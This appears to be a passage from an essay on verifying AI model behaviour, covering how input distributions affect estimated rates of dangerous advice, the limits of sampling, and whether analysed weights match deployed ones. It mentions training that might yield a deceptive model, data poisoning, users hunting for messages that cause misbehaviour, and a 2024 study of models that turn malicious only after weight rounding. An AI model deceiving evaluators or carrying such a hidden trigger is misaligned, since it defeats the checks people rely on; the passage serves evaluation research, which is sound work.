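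Measuring what kinds of questions a model receives can matter more than analyzing the model. Suppose an explanation establishes that a model gives dangerous advice on one in a thousand medical questions and one in a million other questions. If 1% of questions are medical, the model gives dangerous advice on about 11 questions per million. If 20% are medical, it does so on about 200 per million.

Winer's organisation distrusts sampling for studying a model, but he accepts it for studying the model's users. He argues that training adjusts a model's weights to make its behaviour look good, which might produce a model that deceives people, while nothing has adjusted the world in this way. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. A similar exception seems necessary for users who search for messages that make a model misbehave, because their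 messages will not resemble an earlier random sample.

Measuring a model's inputs and calculating how often it will do something can be much more accurate than running it on the same inputs and counting. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a certain quantity in its input exceeds 3. The quantity follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, so the true alarm rate is 0.135%. Someone who runs the model on 1,000 inputs and counts the alarms will typically be wrong by about 86% of the true rate. If she uses the inputs only to estimate the mean and calculates the alarm rate from that, she will typically be wrong by about 10% of the true rate.

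But the bell curve is an assumption about the world. Suppose that one input in a hundred comes from an unusual group of users and has a value of 4. The true alarm rate is then over 1%, but the calculation still gives about 0.15%. Counting alarms in the 1,000 inputs would have found about eleven and revealed the problem.

Paul Christiano distinguishes what follows from a computation from what people must measure about its inputs, which include more than users' messages. When a model uses a calculator or searches the internet, the results are also inputs. An explanation of why the model answers arithmetic questions correctly may need the premise that the calculator works. Christiano accepts that such facts belong in the explanation and wants to learn them from data, while keeping them simple enough to exclude "the model behaves well."

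### Whether the analysed weights are the weights in use

A derivation from a network's weights applies only to a network with those weights. Companies often change a model after researchers have studied it. They may train it further or round its weights to fewer digits so it costs less to run. They may also add hidden instructions to each conversation or send some requests to a different model.

Rounding a model's weights is usually harmless, but in 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues built language models that behaved normally with their original weights and maliciously after rounding by a standard method. A correct explanation of the original weights would have given a user of the rounded model false confidence.

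Someone who has both sets of weights can easily compare them, because a computer can reduce each file to a short fingerprint that almost certainly differs if the files do. People who use a model over the internet do not have the file and can only compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Irena Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 for 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services gave answers with a different statistical pattern from those that Meta's published weights produced.

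This comparison is itself a test and has the same limits as any other test. If a service has changed a model so that it behaves differently on one message in a million, a user who compares answers to a thousand random messages will almost certainly find no difference.
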